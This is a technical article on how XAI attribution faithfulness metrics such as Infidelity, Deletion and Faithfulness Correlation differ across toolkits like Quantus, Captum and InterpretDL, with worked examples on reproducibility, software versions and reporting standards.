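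Deletion metrics remove pixels in order of attribution, so tied attributions can make the score depend on how the sorting function breaks ties. Gradient × input, for example, is exactly 0 for every black pixel in an image of a handwritten digit, and there are often several hundred of them. Their removal order doesn't matter if the baseline is black, but it partly determines the score if the baseline is white or random.

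### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers who work with text usually test faithfulness with a pair of metrics:

comprehensiveness = f(all words) − f(without the top-ranked words)

sufficiency = f(all words) − f(only the top-ranked words)

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.60 without the word "wonderful" and is 0.85 for "wonderful" alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the word is removed (0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30), and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the word is kept (0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05). Lower is better here, because a small drop means the word alone nearly reproduces the prediction. Gipiškis and Kurasova consider Deletion conceptually similar to comprehensiveness, so those two names are also near-synonyms.

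ferret deletes whole words and averages the results over several cut-offs, such as the top 10% and the top 20% of words, while EvalxNLP's "soft" versions blank out part of each word's numerical representation, in proportion to its attribution. If one method gives two words attributions of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, ferret removes the same word first in both cases and the scores are equal. In EvalxNLP they differ, because the sizes of the attributions determine how much of each word the model receives. This is the same divide as between the order formula and the size formula on the small model, but here both toolkits use almost the same names.

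"Sufficiency" has another meaning in Quantus, where it measures how often inputs with similar explanations get the same predicted label. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word in this sense and treats higher scores as better. A method that highlights only "film" in every review the classifier labels positive, and only "the" in every review it labels negative, would get a perfect score because reviews with the same explanation always get the same label. It would probably do badly on the text metric, since "film" alone is weak evidence that a review is positive.

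### Sorting metrics into families

Gipiškis and Kurasova report that Pawlicki and colleagues (2024) identified close to a hundred metrics and found several papers that used the same name for different measurements, and papers that used different names for the same property.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) screened 866 papers in full for *Unifying VXAI*, kept the 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorted more than 400 metrics into 41 families by what each metric does. The largest family, with 119 references, contains metrics that compare explanations with a known answer. Another, with 75, contains tests that use the explanation to decide how to perturb the input. This grouping helps someone choosing a metric, because a family can bring together procedures that a search by name would miss.

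The families are too broad to show exactly how a score was computed, though. Dembinsky and colleagues merged metrics that differ only in, for example, settings, evaluation setup or dataset details, and such differences can reverse rankings. Some families also contain different formulas. The family for explanation size includes both the number of nonzero attributions and their entropy, which is low when a few features dominate. The attribution (50, 50, 0) is smaller than (98, 1, 1) by the count, with two nonzero values rather than three, but larger by entropy, with 0.69 rather than 0.11.

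Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of perturbation can significantly affect results, and they warn that metrics within one category may follow different rationales. They ran no experiments and leave it to future work to find out when metrics agree. Gipiškis and Kurasova object that the framework organizes metrics without setting standards for documenting them.

Groupings can also misplace individual metrics. In their 2023 survey, Le and colleagues sorted metrics by whether features are removed one at a time or cumulatively. They listed Pixel-Flipping as one at a time and Region Perturbation as cumulative, although Quantus describes Region Perturbation as an extension of Pixel-Flipping to larger areas. They correctly placed Quantus' two Monotonicity metrics in different groups, but listed the AIX360 and XAI-Bench versions as a single entry, even though the two can disagree.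 For the function 3x₁ + x₂, the attribution (1, 9) passes AIX360's test but fails the comparison of improvements that BEExAI took from XAI-Bench.

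## Whether scores and rankings survive a change of toolkit

In 2023, Le and colleagues tested how much the choice of toolkit matters. They used the Infidelity metric because four toolkits implemented it, more than implemented any other metric. They left out one of the four, XAI-Bench, because it doesn't specify its input format and would have needed significant changes. They compared the other three with the original code by Yeh and colleagues.

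### One digit, four programs

The experiment used a single image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the digit classifier from the paper that introduced Infidelity. Le and colleagues explained the classifier's prediction with Quantus's implementations of Integrated Gradients, GradientShap and Saliency. They scored the three attributions with each program at its default settings. Lower scores are better.

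| Program | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency | Saliency ÷ Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |

All four programs rank Integrated Gradients first, GradientShap second and Saliency last, but the gaps between the methods' scores differ. GradientShap's score is 4% of the way from Integrated Gradients' to Saliency's in the original code, and 81% of the way in Captum. A reader would therefore group GradientShap with Saliency based on the Captum scores, but with Integrated Gradients based on the other programs' scores.

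No single conversion factor can reconcile the scores, because the ratio to the original score varies with the explanation method. Quantus' score is about 20,000 times the original for Integrated Gradients and about 535,000 times for Saliency. Captum's is about 4,700 times the original for Integrated Gradients and about 740 times for Saliency.

Le and colleagues describe the correlation between the toolkits as relatively strong but don't give a coefficient. On these numbers, the Pearson correlation with the original code is above 0.99 for Quantus and InterpretDL and 0.68 for Captum. The high values are weak evidence of agreement, because each correlation uses only three points, and one extreme value, here Saliency's, is enough to push it close to 1.

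They advise against comparing values from different toolkits, and the table supports this advice. If one paper reported Captum's score for Saliency (7,423) and another reported Quantus' score for Integrated Gradients (24,780), Saliency would look more than three times better, even though every program in the experiment ranked it last.

### Perturbations or scaling?

Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the toolkits' default perturbation functions. The functions do differ, but the scaling constant β fits the pattern in the table better. The two programs that apply β by default, the original code and InterpretDL, give scores below 14, while Captum and Quantus, which don't, give scores above 5,000.

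The square root of an Infidelity score is the typical gap between the predicted and observed drops in the model's output. For Saliency, this gap is 3.2 in the original code, 3.7 in InterpretDL, 86 in Captum and 2,314 in Quantus. A digit classifier's raw outputs are usually in the tens at most, so removing a small square is very unlikely to lower one by 2,000. Nearly all of the gap in Quantus must therefore come from the predicted drops, so its score would mostly reflect the size of the attribution values. The original code scores only the proportions between those values, so it and Quantus may have ranked Saliency last for different reasons.

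"Default settings" also doesn't fully describe the experiment. Captum's code requires the user to supply a perturbation function, so Le and colleagues must have chosen one, but they don't describe it. The obvious candidate is the example in Captum's documentation, which subtracts random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003, but that is hard to reconcile with a score of 5,735. Noise that small would produce that score only if the attribution differed from the gradient by about 900 at a typical pixel. With gradients that steep, brightening one pixel by 1% of its range could change the output by 9.

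InterpretDL's defaults don't fit the experiment either. Its documented code runs PaddlePaddle models, while Captum needs a PyTorch model, so someone had to convert the network or replace InterpretDL's prediction function. InterpretDL's default image size and squares are also too large for a classifier built for digits of 28 × 28 pixels. Using two of the three toolkits therefore required choices that the paper doesn't report, so another researcher trying to repeat the experiment "at default settings" could get different numbers.

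### Three methods allow only six orders

Three methods can be ranked in six orders, so if the three toolkits had ranked them at random, the chance of all three matching the original code would have been 1 in 216. The agreement is therefore unlikely to be pure luck, but it is a weak test because two of the methods are nearly the same.

With a fixed baseline, such as the all-zero one in Quantus' ImageNet notebook, GradientShap's attribution is that of Integrated Gradients plus a random error ε that averages out to zero. Without β, its expected score is:

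Infidelity of GradientShap = Infidelity of Integrated Gradients + average of (I·ε)²

The added term can't be negative, so GradientShap should score slightly worse than Integrated Gradients on average, whatever perturbation the toolkit uses. If Le and colleagues used a fixed baseline, their experiment mostly tested whether four programs ranked a noisy older method below two versions of a newer one.

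Some of the gaps are also small enough to be due to chance. Integrated Gradients and GradientShap differ by 3.5% in Quantus, and GradientShap and Saliency differ by 4.6% in Captum. Both toolkits use only 10 perturbations by default, which can leave a random error much larger than these gaps. Using the same perturbations for every method cancels only part of that error, and Le and colleagues don't mention doing this or repeating the runs.

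A single image also can't show how much the scores vary between images. Papers usually rank methods by their average score over hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the experiment didn't test whether those averages would agree.

### When a ranking has to survive

A change of toolkit can't alter a ranking if the new score depends only on the old one and rises with it. In symbols, for a given input and model:

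new score = g(old score), with the same increasing function g for every attribution

For a ranking to survive a change of toolkit, an attribution that scored lower than another before the change must also score lower afterwards. Adding the squared gaps over 10 perturbations instead of averaging them multiplies every score by 10, and reporting the square root compresses the scores, but neither changes the order.

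*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* uses a narrower form of this condition to decide whether a rewritten metric is still equivalent to its source. The rewritten score must equal a × (old score) + b, where a is positive. Both constants may depend on the input and the model but not on the explanation. (For metrics where lower is better, the paper first reverses the sign.)

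In the 2023 experiment, multiplying every score from the original code by a constant a and adding a constant b can't produce the Captum scores. Such a conversion would preserve the ratio between any two gaps, but the gap between GradientShap and Saliency is 24 times the gap between Integrated Gradients and GradientShap in the original code and about 0.24 times that gap in Captum. A more complicated increasing function could still connect the two sets of scores, because some such function always exists when two short lists are in the same order. The scores alone are therefore not enough to determine whether the ranking had to survive.

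The formulas can. Write p for the predicted drop and d for the observed drop:

without β: average of p² − 2 × average of pd + average of d²

with β: average of d² − (average of pd)² ÷ average of p²

An attribution that predicts every drop exactly and one that is twice as large both score 0 with β, but without β only the first does. Without β, the doubled attribution ties with an all-zero attribution, because both miss every drop by exactly d. With β, the doubled attribution gets the best possible score and the all-zero one gets the worst. No function can therefore convert one kind of score into the other, since attributions that tie under one version can score differently under the other. The adjustment depends on the attribution itself, which explains the earlier reversals on the small model.

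Changing the perturbation has a similar effect, because each perturbation gives more weight to some of an attribution's errors than to others. On 3x₁ + x₂, the correct rates are 3 and 1. Suppose one attribution is (4, 1), which is off by 1 on x₁, and another is (3, 3), which is off by 2 on x₂. These are their Infidelity scores when the perturbation is random noise and the program doesn't apply β:

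| Standard deviation of the noise | (4, 1) | (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on both features | 1 | 4 |
| 10 on both features | 100 | 400 |
| 3 on x₁, 1 on x₂ | 9 | 4 |

Making all the noise ten times larger multiplies both scores by 100 and leaves the ranking alone. Making only the noise on x₁ larger reverses it. (On a model that isn't linear, larger noise on all the features can also reverse a ranking, because the model may respond differently to large changes.)

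Quantus' black squares don't change the black background of handwritten digits, so with a real-valued I an attribution can contain any numbers there without affecting its score. InterpretDL's gray squares change the background, so errors there count. A method that scatters noise over the background could therefore do well in Quantus and badly in InterpretDL. Since Yeh and colleagues treat the perturbation as part of the definition of Infidelity, two toolkits with different default perturbations compute different metrics from the same family.

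### Averages are more fragile

A ranking can survive on every single image and still change in the average. Suppose a second toolkit multiplies all scores for image 1 by 10, for instance because it measures the output differently there:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, first toolkit | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Method B, first toolkit | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Method A, second toolkit | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
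| Method B, second toolkit | 20 | 3 | 11.5 |

Both toolkits rank A above B on image 1 and B above A on image 2. But on average, the first toolkit ranks B higher and the second ranks A higher, because image 1 outweighs image 2 in the second toolkit's average.

Even if a toolkit applies the same increasing function to the scores for every image, the ranking of methods by average score can change. A method that scores 0 and 9 on two images has a higher average than one that scores 4 and 4, but after taking square roots, the scores are 0 and 3 against 2 and 2, and the first method has the lower average. The ranking stays the same if the toolkit multiplies all scores by the same positive number. The toolkit can also add a different amount for each image, since every method gets that amount.

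Researchers can avoid the problem by ranking the methods on each image and then averaging the ranks. This discards the size of the differences between the methods' scores, which is a small loss if those differences depend on the toolkit.

### The same toolkit with 320 settings

Le and colleagues still consider comparisons within a toolkit valuable. That is reasonable if the settings also stay the same, but using the same toolkit doesn't guarantee this. Two Captum users may have written entirely different perturbation functions, and a Quantus user can change almost everything.

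A figure in Hedström and colleagues' paper on Quantus shows how the value that replaces removed pixels affects the ranking of four attribution methods. The methods are Saliency, Integrated Gradients, GradientShap and FusionGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of both the input and the model. The notebook behind the figure uses all four to explain the predictions of VGG-16, an image classifier, for 14 photos.

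The metric is Faithfulness Correlation, which replaces random sets of pixels. The notebook combines five replacement values, four set sizes, two numbers of random sets and two kinds of correlation. It also varies whether to drop the signs of the attributions and whether to rescale them, for a total of 320 settings. The table gives the share of settings in which each method received each rank.

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
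|---|---|---|---|---|
| FusionGrad | 30% | 23% | 21% | 25% |
| Integrated Gradients | 25% | 27% | 22% | 26% |
| GradientShap | 24% | 24% | 29% | 24% |
| Saliency | 21% | 26% | 29% | 25% |

If the order were random, every entry would be about 25%, give or take 2.4 points, and the results are close to that. According to the notebook, no method keeps a consistent rank, and the evaluation may be highly sensitive to its settings.

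But the settings may not be the main cause. The notebook's ten scores range from 0.0015 to 0.10, where a perfect correlation would be 1. When there is no real relationship, a correlation computed from 50 random sets has a typical random error of about 0.14, and averaging over 14 images reduces this to about 0.04. Many of the methods' scores therefore differ by less than the random error. Repeating one setting several times would show how often the order changes by chance, but the notebook doesn't do this.

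The smallest sets also contain only 2 of an image's 50,176 pixels, and the largest contain less than 4%. Replacing so few pixels rarely changes the output much, so there is little change for an attribution to predict.

The notebook also takes the absolute value of each score before ranking the methods, so a correlation of −0.10 ranks above one of 0.05, even though a negative correlation means that the attribution tends to be wrong. In an earlier exercise in the same notebook, which compares the methods on several kinds of metric, GradientShap has a faithfulness score of −0.014 and Integrated Gradients has 0.0009, so taking absolute values moves GradientShap above Integrated Gradients.

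Even when the replacement value is fixed, the methods have no clear order. In the 64 settings that use white pixels, Integrated Gradients comes first 28% of the time and last 22%. The figure shows that rankings vary, but it can't show how much of the variation comes from the replacement value.

### A smaller test with a clearer pattern

Another Quantus tutorial tests Faithfulness Correlation on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes. It trains a small network to 61% accuracy, then scores four explanation methods on 200 images under 12 settings, which combine two replacement values, three set sizes and two kinds of correlation.

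The tutorial gives rank 1 to the lowest score, although higher is better for this metric. A reader who takes rank 1 to mean the winner would conclude that Saliency is the best method, since it has that rank in 8 of the 12 settings. In fact it has the worst score in those 8 settings and never has the best. GradientShap scores best in 6 settings, and Integrated Gradients and Occlusion in 3 each. (Occlusion covers part of the image at a time and records the change in the output.)

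This pattern is clearer than the one in the ImageNet notebook, since a random order would put Saliency last in about 3 of the 12 settings. But the order of the other methods still changes. Occlusion ranks first, second, third and fourth in 3 settings each.

One pair of methods changes places when only the type of correlation changes. With the mean as the replacement value and sets of 2 pixels, the scores are:

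| | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Occlusion | 0.079 | 0.013 |

This looks like the difference between AIX360's and Quantus' versions of Faithfulness Estimate, which also use different correlations. However, the tutorial draws new random sets for each score and uses only 10 per image, which gives each score a random error of about 0.02. Saliency's lead with Spearman correlation could therefore be due to chance.

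### Twelve methods and four baseline values

A larger experiment, the 2023 comparison that used both of Quantus' Monotonicity metrics, has less of this noise. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues scored nine attribution methods on 2,000 ImageNet photos. They added three dummy methods that ignore the model: random numbers, an edge detector and a blob in the center of the image. For the faithfulness metrics, they repeated the evaluation of one classifier, ResNet-50, with black, white, random and uniform baseline values.

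They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Twelve methods form 66 pairs. For Selectivity, τ between any two baseline values was above 0.85, so at most 4 pairs changed order. For Pixel-Flipping and Arya's version of Monotonicity, τ was sometimes below 0.2, so at least 27 pairs changed order, close to the 33 expected from two unrelated rankings.

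Selectivity and Pixel-Flipping give contrasting results even though they differ mainly in whether they remove solid patches or scattered pixels. A likely reason is that a solid patch hides what is underneath whatever its color, while replacing scattered pixels leaves most of the picture visible and adds a texture that depends on the replacement value.

The baseline value also affects how far two metrics agree with each other. With white pixels, τ between Pixel-Flipping and Arya's Monotonicity was −0.67, so the metrics mostly ranked the methods in opposite orders. With uniform values, τ was −0.01, so the rankings were unrelated.

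A stable ranking can still be wrong. On ResNet-50, Selectivity and Pixel-Flipping both ranked the random numbers well, although these contain no information about the model. Stassin and colleagues found no faithfulness metric that ranked all three dummy methods poorly for every model and dataset. They recommend testing several baseline values before concluding that one method is better than another.

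All these scores come from Quantus, so they aren't direct evidence about Captum or InterpretDL. But they show how much a default can matter. If one toolkit defaulted to black and another to white, some of their metrics could rank the same methods very differently, even if the code were otherwise identical.

### Few later comparisons

The experiment by Le and colleagues appears to be the only published one that scores the same attributions with several toolkits. Two later papers cite their survey but don't repeat the experiment. *XAI-Units* cites it for the popularity of OpenXAI and Quantus, and *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate explanations of a model's uncertainty, cites it for the range of qualities that Quantus covers.

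*Does Explainability Transfer?* notes that researchers still report conflicting findings despite standardized implementations. It argues that, because its Quantus settings are fixed, any remaining differences reflect the two families of image models it compares. That claim is too strong, because one family may handle the chosen baseline value better than the other, and the comparison would then partly measure how the models respond to that value.

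A better cross-toolkit test would be fairly easy to run. Captum accepts any perturbation and can apply β, so a researcher could switch β on and give Captum exactly the same altered images as the original code. The two scores should then agree except for rounding, and any larger difference would suggest that the code differs. The researcher could then run the toolkits with their default settings on several hundred images, using methods of similar quality, to see how often the defaults change which method ranks first. Le and colleagues encouraged toolkit developers to check their metrics against each other and against the original implementations.

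## Software versions and what a report must state

A toolkit's scores can also change between versions, because its developers fix bugs and change defaults. The Quantus package page, *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, lists 28 releases and tells users to note the version carefully so that others can reproduce their work. A researcher who updates Quantus and reruns an unchanged script may get different scores.

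### Three changes in Quantus

Version 0.3.0 changed the function that rescales attributions by default. According to the release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms, the developers replaced the old function because it treated positive and negative values differently. The new one divides every value by the largest absolute value, while the old one fits the values between −1 and 1, as Quantus' documentation describes them. The old function apparently scaled the positive and negative values separately, which would have had this effect:

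| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 6 | 3 | −2 |
| Rescaled by the old default | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Rescaled by the new default | 1 | 0.5 | −0.33 |

If the user keeps the signs, both defaults put the features in the same order, so any score that depends only on the order stays the same. Quantus drops signs after rescaling, so if the user drops them, the old default makes x₃ look as influential as x₁, while the new one ranks x₃ last. In that case, if removing x₁, x₂ and x₃ lowers the output by 6, 3 and −2 respectively, switching from the old default to the new one raises the Faithfulness Estimate with Spearman correlation from 0 to 1.

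The old function is still available, but it may not reproduce the old scores in newer versions because version 0.3.0 also fixed a bug in it.

Version 0.3.2 corrected IROF, the metric that removes segments of an image from most to least important. The release note is one line long and mentions two faults, in how the code accumulated perturbations and in how it counted segments. Accumulating means that a removed segment stays removed while the program removes the next one. Suppose an image has three segments that contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to an output of 1. The table gives the average drop in the output over the three steps, where higher is better:

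| Order of removal | Segments stay removed | Each segment returns before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Least important first | 0.57 | 0.33 |

If the program restores each segment before removing the next, it removes each one from the full image exactly once, so the average is the same in any order and the best and worst attributions would get the same score. A counting error such as skipping the last segment would distort the results less, lowering the score for the best order from 0.77 to 0.65.

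The release note doesn't give the size of the error in real scores. Le and colleagues used version 0.3.1, the last release before the correction, for their survey. Their experiment covered only Infidelity, so the IROF error doesn't affect it. Anyone who published IROF scores from that version should probably recompute them.

Version 0.6.0 replaced the code of five faithfulness metrics: Pixel-Flipping, both kinds of Monotonicity, Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate. The new code processes a whole batch at once instead of one example at a time, and runs about 12 times faster. The formulas were supposed to stay the same, but the developers also adapted the shared functions that compute correlations, areas under curves and baseline values, so a mistake in one would affect several metrics. For example, if a function computed the "mean" baseline by averaging the pixels of the whole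 batch instead of each image, an image's score would depend on which other images were in its batch.

Smaller fixes can also change results. Quantus corrected how it replaces features with a baseline value (version 0.2.2), how it handles softmax (0.3.5 and 0.4.4), and Max-Sensitivity (0.4.2). Its *Releases* page describes version 0.5.2 as fixing an "indent bug in metrics". Python uses indentation to decide which lines belong to a loop, so a wrong indent can change a result without an error message.

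Before version 0.2.0, users passed all settings in one list, and the program could overlook a misspelled name and run with the default instead. A paper from that time may report a setting that the program never used.

### How the developers checked version 0.6.0

The developers compared the outputs of the old and new code over 30 random runs per sample. For deterministic metrics, which give the same score every time, they used np.allclose, which checks whether numbers are equal within a small tolerance. The default tolerance is a relative difference of about 0.001%, which allows for little more than rounding.

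That doesn't work for metrics with random steps. Faithfulness Correlation draws 100 random sets of features by default, so even two runs of the same code give different scores. For these metrics, the developers used statistical tests such as the t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. They reported strong agreement in over 90% of cases.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a t-test can miss a small difference when scores are noisy. With 30 runs of each version and the usual 5% threshold, a pass rate of "over 90%" could come from identical code, which would pass about 95% of the tests, or from code that shifted every score by 0.18 standard deviations, which would still pass about 90%.

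For Faithfulness Correlation, a shift of that size would be about 0.018 when the true correlation is near zero. That is small compared with the random error for a single image, but averaging over 1,000 images reduces the random error to about 0.003 without reducing the shift. The highest score in the Quantus ImageNet notebook was only 0.10, so a shift of 0.018 is not negligible there. The shift wouldn't change the ranking of attribution methods if it affected them all equally, but a coding error might affect some more than others.

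The t-test also compares only averages. If the new code mistakenly drew 10 random sets instead of 100, the average score would stay about the same while the noise roughly tripled, and the code would usually still pass the test.

To show that two versions are equivalent, the developers would need to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and show that the true difference is very likely smaller. If the limit were 0.01, a standard equivalence test on one image would need at least 540 runs of each version. It would be much easier to give both versions the same random sets of features. The scores should then match except for rounding error, and np.allclose could check them like any other scores.

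Still, the developers did compare the old code with the new and published how they did it, which gives users something to judge.

### What makes a score reproducible

Le and colleagues ask researchers to report the toolkit version and settings along with the metric's name. They call comparisons between published scores "meaningless" when the toolkit and its parameters are unknown. Quantus' guidelines add advice on running an evaluation, and differences between the toolkits' code suggest a few more items to report.

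| What to state | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|
| Metric, toolkit and version | Le and colleagues |
| Every setting, including defaults | Le and colleagues; Quantus' guidelines single out the perturbation, the rescaling and the signs |
| Raw outputs or probabilities | Differences between toolkits |
| Preprocessing, such as resizing images | Quantus' guidelines warn that it can affect attributions; InterpretDL's resizing shows why to report it |
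| Random seed and number of runs | Differences between toolkits |
| Score of a random attribution | Quantus' guidelines recommend this control but don't mention reporting it |
| Code that produced the attributions | Differences between toolkits |

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of random numbers. But a new version of the code may use that sequence in a different order, as code that processes inputs in batches easily can, and the same seed then produces different perturbations. The seed is therefore only useful if the report also states the software version.

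Even a careful list of settings can be incomplete. In Quantus' ImageNet tutorial, the call to Faithfulness Correlation specifies seven settings, including the number and size of the random sets, the black baseline and the Pearson correlation, but not the rescaling function, whose default changed in version 0.3.0. The old default could affect the Pearson correlation if an image's attributions had mixed signs, but the new one can't, because it divides all of an image's attributions by the same number.

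A script can save a Quantus metric's parameters, including the defaults, next to the scores by reading the metric's get_params property. However, according to Quantus' documentation, IROF doesn't store the choice between probabilities and raw outputs, so researchers have to record it separately.

Quantus has had a built-in random explanation method, which can serve as the random control, since version 0.1.4. BEExAI's Faithfulness Correlation function takes the real attributions, random attributions, and attributions for a random model as inputs.

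Le and colleagues mostly follow their own advice. They give a version number or a code identifier for nearly every toolkit in the survey, so a reader can find the code they used. However, they don't report the perturbation function for Captum, and a version number can't replace that information.

### The XAI Evaluation Card

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a standard form, the XAI Evaluation Card, for papers that introduce a metric. They modeled it on model cards, which describe what a machine learning model does and where it works. Their review of eleven surveys found that papers often introduce metrics without naming the quality they measure, and rarely test how sensitive the scores are to the settings. The card has four parts:

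| Part | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, the qualities it measures, and whether the evidence comes from a computed test, ordinary people or experts at work |
| Scope and context | Type of model and data, whether explanations cover one prediction or the whole model, and the metric's assumptions |
| Implementation and validation | Link to the code, tests of the metric, ways to game it, known failures |
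| Relationships and limitations | Similar metrics, what to do when they disagree, when not to use the metric |

The filled-in card for Deletion names faithfulness as the target and lists the assumption that the baseline value is meaningful and doesn't "artificially break the model". Under validation, it reports that the score is highly sensitive to the baseline value. The main limitation listed is that removing pixels can produce images unlike any in the model's training data, so the score may measure how well the model handles missing data. If Deletion and Insertion disagree, the card gives priority to Deletion when users must know which features the model requires, such as in a safety audit.

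This card contains a lot of information about the metric, but not enough to reproduce a score. The template covers whether code exists and where to find it, but has no field for the version, default settings, seed or number of samples. The example lists "probability or logit outputs" as a model requirement for Deletion without specifying which the code uses, and includes a warning about the baseline value without giving the one in the linked code. The link leads to the current main version of a file, which can change after publication. A link to a fixed version would avoid this.

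Part of the reason is that the card describes a metric, while a score comes from a particular run. A paper that uses Quantus to compare six attribution methods doesn't introduce a metric, so it wouldn't need a card. Yet readers are most likely to compare scores from papers like this one. A short second form for each run could cover the missing items, and a toolkit could fill in most of it automatically.

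Gipiškis and Kurasova call the template a minimal standard. They acknowledge that it doesn't settle which qualities an explanation should have, or whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another. It requires no particular validation, and authors can mark a field as not applicable if they give a reason. To encourage adoption, they suggest starting with workshops, adding the card to the checklists that conferences already use, and having language models draft the factual fields.

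### Tests with known answers

Good documentation identifies the code that produced a score, but that code can still be wrong. Programmers usually check code by running it on cases where they know the correct result. For a metric, a linear model is a convenient case because they can work out the score by hand.

CrucibleXAI's documentation has such an example for Infidelity. For the model 2x + 3y and the attribution (2, 3), the score should be about 0 because the attribution predicts every change in the output exactly.

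But checking only for a score of 0 misses many faults. On the small model 3x₁ + x₂ at (2, 4), removing one feature at a time, the gradient scores 0 whether or not the code applies β, and whether it averages or adds the squared errors. Gradient × input, which is the wrong kind of attribution for a real-valued I, gets a different score from each version: 90 with the published formula, 2.88 with β, and 180 if the code adds the squared errors instead of averaging them.

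CrucibleXAI's fixed grades can also be too high for wrong attributions. By default, the library adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attribution of (3, 3) for 2x + 3y makes x 50% too important, but its expected score is 0.01, which the library would grade "excellent".

PyTorch Geometric, a library for neural networks that work on graphs, has automatic tests of this kind in Debian's *test_fidelity.py*. One test uses a dummy model that returns each node's features unchanged. The explanation can only scale all of a node's features together, so the largest feature remains the largest and the predicted class doesn't change. Both fidelity scores, which measure how often the prediction changes, must therefore be exactly 0.

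Another test checks a combined score, the weighted harmonic mean of the first fidelity score and 1 minus the second. With fidelity scores of 0.6 and 0.2 and weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the result should be 1 ÷ (0.2/0.6 + 0.8/0.8) = 0.75.

For some metrics that use random sampling, a known answer can replace a statistical test. On a linear model with a zero baseline and raw outputs, the gradient × input values of any set of features add up to the drop in output when that set is removed. Faithfulness Correlation, computed with Pearson correlation, should then be 1 whichever sets the program draws, unless all the drops are equal, which makes the correlation undefined. Quantus' developers could have used this to check version 0.6.0 without a t-test. With attributions of mixed signs, the same test would also have exposed the error in the old rescaling function. If each set contained one of the three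 features in the earlier example, the correlation would have been 0.99 instead of 1.

Some of the hand-built models in *XAI-Units*, including a small network that computes a weighted sum, could also be used to test metric code. In one of these models, certain features add the same amount to the raw output of every class. Removing such a feature changes the raw outputs but not the probabilities, so testing a metric on this model would show which of the two it uses. The package also depends on metric code. It has no correct attributions to compare with for its models of general logical formulas, and uses Infidelity as the default metric for them.

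*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* tests the metrics on a larger scale, in two experiments with datasets of 52,000 synthetic images. It uses transparent models, for which researchers can obtain perfectly faithful explanations. A good faithfulness metric should give these explanations a perfect score. If it doesn't, the formula may be unsuitable or the code may be wrong. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone, but they can check by calculating it by hand for two or three features, because this follows the formula without using the code.

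## What a common standard settles and what it only decides

Correct code and full documentation do not determine which settings researchers should use. Two teams can disclose every default, pass every test with a known answer and still publish opposite rankings because one paints removed pixels black and the other blurs them. A community could end such disagreements by adopting a reference implementation, one version of the code that everyone agrees to use for reported scores. Researchers disagree about how much to standardize.

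### Standardize, adapt or disclose

Le and colleagues want standard datasets and benchmarks. Only five of the 17 toolkits in their survey included data with ground-truth explanations, and only three of those let users run a benchmark on it. They ask toolkit developers to add benchmarks and researchers to contribute new metrics to an existing toolkit. OpenXAI comes closest to this, with fixed data, models and settings, and public leaderboards.

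Quantus's developers also want standardized evaluation, but they tell users that a metric's settings "may (and should) change" with the task and the data. Researchers designed most metrics for image classification, and an 8 × 8 patch has no obvious counterpart in a table of loan applications. The advice is sound for a single project but hard to combine with a leaderboard, because two users who follow it carefully will end up with different settings.

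Gipiškis and Kurasova don't prescribe a metric. They call their Evaluation Card "explicitly non-prescriptive" because they don't want to impose one way of evaluating on a field that ranges from tabular data to deep vision models. Disclosure lets readers see a disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, ask for standards that balance flexibility and consistency, with separate benchmarks for fields such as healthcare and finance. This goal doesn't determine which settings should be flexible and which should be fixed, because that depends on what each setting does.

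### Errors, conventions and questions

Some differences between toolkits are errors, where the code doesn't do what its own formula or documentation describes. People can usually agree on how to fix these, even if they disagree about other things.

Other differences are conventions, where any choice works as long as every toolkit makes the same one. For example, whether Infidelity adds or averages the squared gaps doesn't affect rankings.

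The remaining differences change what the metric measures. Replacing an applicant's income with zero tests what the model would predict for someone with no income, while replacing it with the average tests what it would predict for a typical earner. Both versions can be correct and still rank two attributions in opposite orders.

As a rough test, a choice is a convention if everyone could switch to the other option at once without changing any ranking. If rankings could change, and neither option contradicts the metric's stated purpose, the options measure different things.

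| Choice | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to keep removed segments removed in IROF | Error | Good and bad attributions can get the same score |
| Dropping the sign of the observed change, but not of the predicted one, in BEExAI's Infidelity | Error | A perfect prediction gets a bad score |
| Adding or averaging squared gaps | Convention | Every score changes by the same factor |
| Area under or over the curve | Convention | "Better" changes direction for everyone |
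| Which formula gets the name Monotonicity | Convention | Only the label changes |
| Baseline value | Question | Each value is a different idea of a missing feature |
| Binary or real-valued perturbations | Question | One suits contributions, the other suits rates |
| Scaling constant β | Question | With it, only the proportions count |
| Average or maximum sensitivity | Question | One describes the typical case, the other the worst |

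Some choices don't fit clearly into either category. The number of perturbations affects only the precision of the score, so a standard only needs to set a minimum. A metric should use whichever output the attribution explains, raw outputs or probabilities, and a toolkit could check for a mismatch.

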